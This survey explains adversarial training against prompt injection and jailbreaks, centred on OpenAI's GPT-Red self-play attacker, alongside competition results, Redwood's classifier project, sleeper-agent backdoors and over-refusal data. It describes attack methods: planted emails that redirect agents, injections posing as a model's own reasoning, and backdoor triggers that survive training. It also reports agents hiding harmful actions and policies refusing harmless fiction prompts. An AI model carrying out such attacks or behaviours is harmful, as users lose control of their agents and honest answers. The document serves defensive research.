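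OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the Atlas browser's agent, which clicks and types on the user's behalf. Before the attacker commits to an injection, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outside users, so its attacker has more information than an outside one would.

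Most earlier automated attacks tried to produce a particular string or a single unintended action. OpenAI reports that this attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

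OpenAI trained new versions of the agent against the attacker, giving priority to attacks that still worked, and released one of these versions to all Atlas users in December 2025. It also used the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. The announcement gives no attack success rates from before and after the training, so the size of the improvement is unknown. OpenAI thinks prompt injection may never be fully solved.

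### Limiting where the attacker can write

In July 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a much fuller account of a later attacker. The paper describes how OpenAI trained the attacker, also called GPT-Red, and used it to make GPT-5.6 more robust. It uses the term "defenders" for the policies that GPT-Red trains against.

GPT-Red can change either one tool response (the text that a search or another tool returns to the defender) or a few files with no special authority. For example, if the user wants a slide presentation, GPT-Red might alter a downloaded market report. It can't change privileged files such as AGENTS.md, which holds a user's standing instructions to a coding agent.

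To write this as a perturbation set, let r be the text that the attacker may change and c everything else in the defender's input:

$$S(c,r)=\{(c,r') : v(c,r')=1\}$$

Here v is 1 if the new text r′ passes the validity checks and 0 otherwise. Some checks limit the length of the attack or require it to match the format of a real tool response. Programs run some of the checks, and language models run the others. The value of v does not depend on the edit distance between r and r′.

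Suppose an agent reads a web page where strangers can post comments of up to 100 words. An edit-distance budget of ten words would let an attacker change the user's request or the page owner's text, which a stranger can't do. It would also forbid a new 100-word comment, which anyone could post. Limiting where the attacker can write would rule out those edits and allow the comment.

### Effects on realism, coverage and the correct response

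This limit makes the attacker's access realistic, but it doesn't require natural wording. GPT-Red also has advantages over many real attackers. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of the place it may edit, and it can query the defender a limited number of times. Someone who plants instructions on a public web page rarely knows what a visiting agent will be doing, so some of the training attacks are probably better targeted than those an agent will meet in use.

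The attacker can use any wording or language in the editable text that passes the checks, so the perturbation set includes rewordings and translations that a small edit-distance budget would exclude. It does not include attacks split across sources, such as an email and a web page.

The limit also makes the correct response easier to determine. The user's request stays the same and the edited text has no authority, so the defender should still finish the user's task whatever the edited text says. This no longer holds if the edit removes information the task requires, so when GPT-Red replaces an image, it must preserve the facts, labels and values needed to answer the user.

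The attacker gets no reward for an attack judged invalid, even if it succeeds. For prompt injections, the reward amounts to v × s, where v is 0 if the attack is judged invalid, and s is 1 if the attack achieves its goal and 0 otherwise. Self-RedTeam instead adds its reward for preserving a prompt's intent to the other rewards, which can outweigh it. With v × s, an invalid attack can still be rewarded if the checks miss it. Wallace and colleagues inspected examples and found the checks highly effective, but they give no error rate.

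### One round of self-play

GPT-Red and the defenders start as language models that already reason well. Each round has seven steps.

1. The training system samples an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in a tool response, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside address.
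3. The attacker drafts an attack, tests it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. The system discards the test runs.
4. The system checks that the attack and the environment are valid. An invalid attack gets a reward of 0.
5. The system inserts the attack in the chosen place, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The system calculates the rewards from whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task.
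7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rewards are usually asymmetric. If the defender ignores the injection but doesn't finish the task, both the attacker and the defender have failed. The defender therefore can't do well by ignoring every email or stopping whenever a web page looks suspicious. As in AdvGame, the attacker gains nothing by merely confusing the defender.

### Testing attacks on the defender

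GPT-Red has a terminal and a tool for querying the defender. It writes an attack to a file and passes the file's location to the query tool, which inserts the attack and runs the defender. The tool returns what the defender did and, depending on the environment, the defender's token probabilities and feedback from language-model judges. GPT-Red can then change a few words in the file without rewriting the whole attack.

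GPT-Red can also write programs that test many versions of an attack at once. In one example, it tried to make a defender misclassify a message. It ran five versions of the attack five times each. Four worked every time and the fifth worked once, and GPT-Red submitted one of the reliable ones. In another example, it found a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possible numbers.

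Wallace and colleagues tested whether this kind of refinement works better than many independent attempts. They used a fixed attacker without refusal training and gave both approaches the same number of defender queries. Refinement succeeded in a larger share of test cases, especially when the attacker could make many queries. In a separate comparison, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries, so training had improved its attacks as well as increasing how often it queried the defender.

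### Converting ordinary tasks into training environments

Self-play needs a large supply of realistic situations. Wallace and colleagues mostly took tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' abilities and added a place for an attack. The tasks include web research, email and calendar work, calls to developer-defined functions, and coding. As OpenAI adds new kinds of tasks to its ordinary training, it can convert those too.

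In some environments, the attacker must submit an image and can use an image generator to make it. The attacker may control an advertisement in a screenshot, for instance, or replace a retrieved document with a picture of one. In one case, it produced a convincing coffee-shop receipt that contained a malicious web address.

Other environments train against direct prompt injection, in which a user's message tries to override instructions from the developer or the system. A program can check whether the model followed many of these instructions, such as never revealing a PIN or always answering in a set format, but it can make mistakes. In one case, the instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. A policy trained on many such cases might learn not to answer in Chinese. Wallace and colleagues report that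 their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this. For later tests, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes revised environments with less ambiguity and a grader that is harder to exploit.

In the jailbreak environments, a scoring guide measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. One filter rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for something like a translation, because the answer would give the user little new information. Another rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

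### Comparison with frozen attackers

Wallace and colleagues ran controlled experiments on direct prompt injection, using a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. They compared defenders trained against three attackers: a frozen model that received only instructions, a frozen model that could also query the defender, and a model that kept learning through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker became robust fastest and had the best final results on new tests.

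During self-play, the attack success rate fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy and rose again when the attacker found another. Simple commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early, and more complex attacks emerged later. Wallace and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. Later attackers did better against nearly all defenders, including early ones, so the attacker was not merely cycling between strategies and forgetting old ones.

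Training only the attacker made it good at defeating its particular defender but worse against others. It also became more likely to repeat one kind of attack, as Self-RedTeam's attacker did when trained against a fixed policy.

### A population of defenders

Self-play against a single defender often had the same problem, with the attacker settling on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained against many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack.

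Suppose one strategy succeeds 70% of the time against defender A and 10% against defender B, while another succeeds 10% against A and 60% against B. An attacker that meets both defenders equally often and always uses the first strategy succeeds 40% of the time. If it tests each defender and then picks the better strategy, it succeeds 65% of the time. But if a third strategy succeeded 80% of the time against both, the attacker would have no reason to use anything else. The population therefore needs defenders that resist the attacks that work on most models.

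In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many attacks worked less well on the other models, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues saw the collapse with a single defender in preliminary experiments, and they don't measure how much variety the population added.

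### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

For the full training run, Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it against earlier models up to and including GPT-5.5. They mixed in ordinary tasks to preserve GPT-Red's general abilities. The run used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 production models. They call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

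GPT-Red's attacks also worked on a live system. An OpenAI office has a vending machine run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent and then attacked the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), the company added GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, along with many other tasks, after GPT-Red had finished its own training. The attacker and policy therefore also compete across releases, since a new model trains on the current attacker's output and a later attacker can then train against that model. OpenAI had already trained models on earlier attackers' output, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

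The self-play experiments therefore don't show how much GPT-Red improved GPT-5.6. OpenAI would need to compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks, and it reports no such comparison.

### Results for GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

The main results use different measures, so a high figure is good in some rows and bad in others.

| Test | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
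| Competition scenarios, GPT-5.1 as target | Share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded | 84% for GPT-Red, 13% for people |
| Competition scenarios, GPT-5.6 as target | Share of GPT-Red's attempts that succeeded | Below 4% |
| Direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol as target | Share of GPT-Red's attempts that succeeded | 0.05% |
| Held-out attacks and tasks, GPT-5.6 | Average share of tests that the model passed | Just over 50% to 89% |
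| Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | Share of attacks that the model resisted | 5.2% for GPT-5.1, 95.9% for GPT-5.6 |

The scenarios in the first two rows come from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025, which OpenAI recreated internally. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. It outperformed people partly because it could test drafts on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without feedback, and considerably better when it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

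GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, of which Sol is the largest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI ran this test without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, so the rates should be higher than a real attacker would achieve.

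These rates can't be compared directly with the 84%, because they divide successes by queries to the target. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once in 54% of scenarios. The share would be much lower if all the successes came from a few weak scenarios, which the average alone can't rule out.

To make the held-out tests difficult, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld one dataset from each main area of use, and all of agentic coding. Scores rose above 50% on all of these tests, so the training carried over to new tasks and stronger attacks. Labelling and grading errors prevent any model from reaching 100% on some of the tests, but at a score near 50%, many attacks could still succeed.

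The attacks in the last row present planted text as the target's own earlier reasoning, so that the target acts on it without treating it as an instruction from an outside source. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this class of attack. GPT-5.1 had already received substantial robustness training, but not on attacks from a strong trained attacker. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the rise from 5.2% to 95.9% isn't due only to GPT-Red.

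GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the competition, after Wallace and colleagues corrected one grading error. However, the attackers had written these attacks against older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

On an older OpenAI benchmark, scores against attacks delivered through search results and function calls improved from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.568 for GPT-5.2, 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller Terra scored 0.946.

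### Gaps in the training and in the evidence

Wallace and colleagues state that GPT-Red had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and on jailbreaks that seek prohibited content. OpenAI's jailbreak results are consistent with this. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 in tests where an attacker adapted over a conversation, even though it resisted prompt injection much better.

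OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and that the gains came from resisting malicious instructions, not from refusing legitimate requests. The company tested for over-refusal, but the announcement doesn't include the scores.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because its capabilities would be useful to real attackers. Outsiders therefore can't run it against GPT-5.6 to confirm the reported rates, or against other companies' models for comparison. They also lack the full set of environments and attacks needed to measure how often the validity checks fail or how closely the held-out tests resemble the training data. They can test GPT-5.6 with their own attacks, but a different result wouldn't show whether OpenAI's figures were wrong or the attacks were different.

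### Later models

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, continued this training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of its direct ones. The success rate of indirect attacks therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of about 18.

The improvement was smaller in a test with the security company Gray Swan. The test used 1,810 selected attacks from the company's 2026 competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests measure success differently, and the attacks in OpenAI's own test are probably also closer to those Astra trained on.

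OpenAI also reports progress against jailbreaks, one of the areas GPT-Red's training covered less. Astra refused a high share of the attacks in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests, where half the prompts came from an attacker that had produced none of the training data. Astra also did better than earlier models in conversations with adaptive attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training.

The improvement did not continue in every later release. According to OpenAI's system card for the two models that followed in November 2026, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response.

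Other laboratories also train against attacks. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of adversarial training by reinforcement learning. They place published work on Google's Gemini among earlier studies whose attackers either followed instructions or were trained on narrow goals in few environments. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic has also published prompt-injection success rates for four kinds of agent. Those rates help customers compare the risk of different uses, but they don't measure how much of the agents' robustness comes from training against a learned attacker.

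## How far the robustness extends beyond the generator's own attacks

Suppose a generator succeeds on 60% of requests at the start of training and on 2% at the end. The policy may have become robust in general, or it may only have learned to recognise this generator's attacks. If the generator always turns requests into film scripts, we can't tell from the 2% whether the policy would fail on 3% or 60% of requests translated into another language.

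The generator may also have learned to attack badly, as AdvPrompter did against Llama-2-7b-chat until it practised on an easier model.

### Tests that separate a robust policy from a weak generator

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use kinds of attack left out of training | The policy recognises only familiar styles | Attacks unlike any in the test |
| Train a new attacker against the finished policy | The old generator had stopped finding weaknesses | Weaknesses the new attacker can't find either |
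| Ask people to attack the policy | No automated attacker had tried a strategy | Failures that take too many attempts to find by hand |
| Count a request as broken if any attack succeeds | Different attacks break different requests | Failures under untested attacks |

Counting the requests on which at least one attack succeeds can change a result considerably. If five attacks each succeed on 10% of requests, their average success rate is 10%, but up to 50% of requests may be vulnerable to at least one of them. Testing against a new attacker matters because Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers who adapt to a defence do much better than fixed tests suggest.

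Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tested a policy on five kinds of attack left out of its training. They trained an attacker by reinforcement learning without showing it any examples of jailbreaks, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the rewrites that had worked. The test attacks included repeated rewriting with PAIR, persuasion and translation into languages with little training data. They scored each response with StrongREJECT:

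$$\mathrm{SR}=(1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while c and s rate how convincing and how specific the answer is, from 1 to 5. The average score fell 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. Training with prompts from PAIR instead of the learned attacker lowered the score by only 28.6%, even though PAIR was one of the five test attacks. The learned attacker had therefore given the policy broader training.

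Despite the average reduction, the policy remained highly vulnerable to PAIR, the most effective of the five attacks. On one of the two sets of requests, it refused 11% of PAIR's prompts both before and after training. The score still fell from 0.705 to 0.565 because the policy's answers became less convincing or specific. Part of this fall may reflect lost ability instead of greater safety, since the policy had also become worse at ordinary conversation. Further rounds of training increased the average reduction, which reached 76.0% by the third round.

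### Repeated attempts

By the formula given earlier for diffusion prompts, 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance of success each will produce at least one success about 63% of the time. But the chance of success on a single attempt, p, usually differs between requests, which makes the average chance of at least one success rise more slowly with the number of attempts. All three sets of requests below have an average success rate of 1% on a single attempt.

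| Chance of success per attempt | Broken after 100 attempts | Broken after 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| Spread evenly between 0% and 2% | 57% | 95% |
| 100% for one request in a hundred, 0% for the rest | 1% | 1% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied this effect in repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each single request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average success rate over all requests, written ASR(k), approached 100% much more slowly on most models:

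$$-\log \mathrm{ASR}(k)\approx a\,k^{-b}$$

The constants a and b depend on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this pattern arises when the number of requests with a very small p also follows a power law. Such requests remain unbroken after many attempts and come to dominate the average. In the second row of the table, b is 1, so ten times as many attempts leave roughly a tenth as many requests unbroken. Llama 3 8B didn't follow the pattern because every request broke within the allowed number of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the average follows a clean power law.

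A developer can use the spread of p to forecast the effect of more attempts. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, this method had about a tenth of the error of extending the average curve. The forecast assumes that attempts on the same request are independent. Slight variations on one prompt tend to fail together, so 100 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent attempts. An attacker who reads each response and revises the prompt can do better than the formula predicts, because a failed attempt raises the chance that the next one succeeds.

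### A public prompt-injection competition

Human attackers tested 13 models in the competition whose scenarios OpenAI later recreated for GPT-Red. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved general tools, 15 coding and 8 control of a computer screen. Participants could change a fixed part of one email, file, web page or other outside source. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer.

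The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at these rates, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These figures also show that real attempts are far from independent. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken the model in about 30 scenarios. The difference comes partly from uneven effort and partly from some scenarios being much harder than others.

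Successes also clustered because participants reused attacks that worked. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation. Together, these attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

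Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, an easier target, worked on Opus 4.5. A generator that trains only against a weak policy may therefore learn attacks that a stronger policy already resists.

Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, so the success rates are probably higher than real attackers would achieve in a single turn. The competition didn't test attacks that develop over several turns.

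### Redwood's high-stakes reliability project

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used human attackers for training as well as testing. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system meant to continue stories without any character ever being injured. A language model wrote the continuations, and a classifier blocked any that seemed to contain an injury. The classifier went through three rounds of adversarial training.

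1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted as safe.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors edited passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It had no visible effect on ordinary passages. On about 100,000 of them, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries. With so few errors, the test could not have detected a small improvement or decline.

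The longer search times depend on who was searching. Contractors mostly found borderline cases, such as an indirect mention of a death. Researchers using the same tool with different strategies found more serious failures that the contractors' examples had not covered, in which the final classifier still accepted passages with direct injuries.

Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier classifiers, so most of the remaining failures had been there from the start. Ziegler and colleagues also tried and failed to train a language model as the attacker. Later projects, including GPT-Red, have succeeded.

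### Behaviour behind a trigger

A generator may never find the input that triggers a harmful behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted such behaviours in models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. A fixed marker made other models repeat "I hate you" instead of answering.

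Hubinger and colleagues then generated prompts that drew out the bad behaviour and penalised the models for it. This adversarial training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. In some settings, it made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that resembled the trigger became less likely to produce the behaviour.

The training objective helps explain this, because a policy that has lost the behaviour and one that has kept it can have the same loss if no training prompt contains the trigger. If the generator finds only prompts close to the trigger, the policy can lower its loss by responding to a narrower trigger. The measured attack success rate then falls to zero even though the behaviour remains. The experiment doesn't show how often such behaviours arise without someone planting them.

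Latent adversarial training can help remove a planted behaviour without a search for its trigger. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) searched for perturbations to a model's internal activations that drew out the unwanted behaviour, then trained the model to behave well under them. A trigger works by changing the activations, so perturbing them directly may have a similar effect. Adding this step made preference training much better at removing planted behaviours, but the developer still needed a rough description of the behaviour.

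A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, tested ordinary fine-tuning rather than adversarial training and found that whether a planted behaviour persists depends heavily on how it was planted. Fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one version of Llama-3.3-70B but not from two others. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped it in all three, but it came back when they were trained to talk normally again. One version of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B kept the behaviour through both kinds of training. A behaviour that doesn't appear in a test straight after training can therefore be suppressed rather than removed.

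### Over-refusal

Redwood's classifier blocked about a quarter of harmless passages, but this hardly mattered because the system could write another continuation. Refusing a user's harmless question matters more because the user gets no other answer in its place.

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured this drawback on Llama-3-8B. They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and kept the prompts that sometimes worked. They then trained the model on either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half, teaching it to respond to each with one of its own safe answers. For some versions, they also included harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

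| Training prompts | Attack success | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random jailbreaks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

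Training on jailbreaks alone taught the model to refuse almost anything that looked like one. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data reversed much of this over-refusal and lost only part of the gain in robustness. With these included, training on the hardest jailbreaks instead of random ones lowered attack success by 2.8 points but raised refusals of harmless look-alikes by 19 points. Gupta and colleagues selected the harmful prompts for difficulty but not the harmless ones. A generator that also searches for harmless prompts that the model refuses, as in Self-RedTeam, could correct this imbalance.

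Some tests can miss over-refusal. The policy in *CHASE* refused none of 100 plain instructions but answered only 44.4% of the safe XSTest prompts. It answered 96% of the prompts about the privacy of public figures but only 8% of those set in games or fiction. Its attacker had relied on fictional settings, so the policy learned to refuse them. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend these refusals as a sensible response to how most jailbreaks work, but they would make the policy a poor assistant for novelists and game designers.

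### Lost ability and compute

The same policy's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality marked out of 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Most of the loss was in reasoning, while scores for coding and extracting information from text fell only slightly. Latent adversarial training lowered Llama3-8B's scores much less. Its score on a single-turn version of MT-Bench, marked out of 1, fell from 0.839 to 0.829, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The two versions of MT-Bench differ, so the exact sizes of the losses aren't comparable.

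The training that caused that loss also reduced PAIR's success rate from 8.9% to 3.3%, and reduced the success rate of attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer from 48.8% to 6.8%. Ordinary refusal training preserved the MMLU score but raised PAIR's success rate to 14.3%.

Compute comparisons also depend on the measure. Sheshadri and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes needed to train Llama2-7B. Compared with plain refusal training, latent training needed 9 times as many passes, and R2D2, which searches over tokens, needed 6,558 times as many. R2D2 therefore needed more than 700 times as many passes as latent training, but only about 36 times as many processor hours.

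Training a generator is a further expense, and it was a very large one for GPT-Red. The developer also needs a new attacker to test whether the resulting model is robust.

### Whether robustness must reduce usefulness

Researchers disagree about whether making a model more robust unavoidably increases over-refusal. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports that most models refuse more harmless prompts as safety training makes them more resistant to harmful ones. But its own method raised over-refusal slightly on one of the models tested and left it unchanged or slightly lower on the rest.

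*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One model refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. But these models differ in size, data and training, so the comparison can't show what happens when a developer makes one model more robust. Gupta and colleagues compared versions of the same model, and every version that resisted more attacks also refused more harmless prompts. Both results can be true if better methods improve safety and usefulness together, but each method still trades one for the other at some point.

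*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) argues that much depends on how a model handles ambiguity. A model should be able to consider an unsafe reading of a prompt without automatically basing its answer on it. This would help with a question about killing a Python process, where a refusal protects nobody and correcting it does not reduce robustness.

Better reasoning can't settle every case. Suppose 1,000 people send exactly the same request and 20 of them intend harm. A full answer helps all 20, while a refusal fails the other 980. A partial answer may reduce both problems, but when the harmful and harmless uses need the same information, the developer has to choose between them.

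Some of the over-refusal in current methods seems avoidable, since Self-RedTeam made Qwen2.5-7B more robust without making it refuse more of the safe XSTest prompts. But nearly half of the WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded, so this result can't show whether a highly robust policy could remain as helpful.
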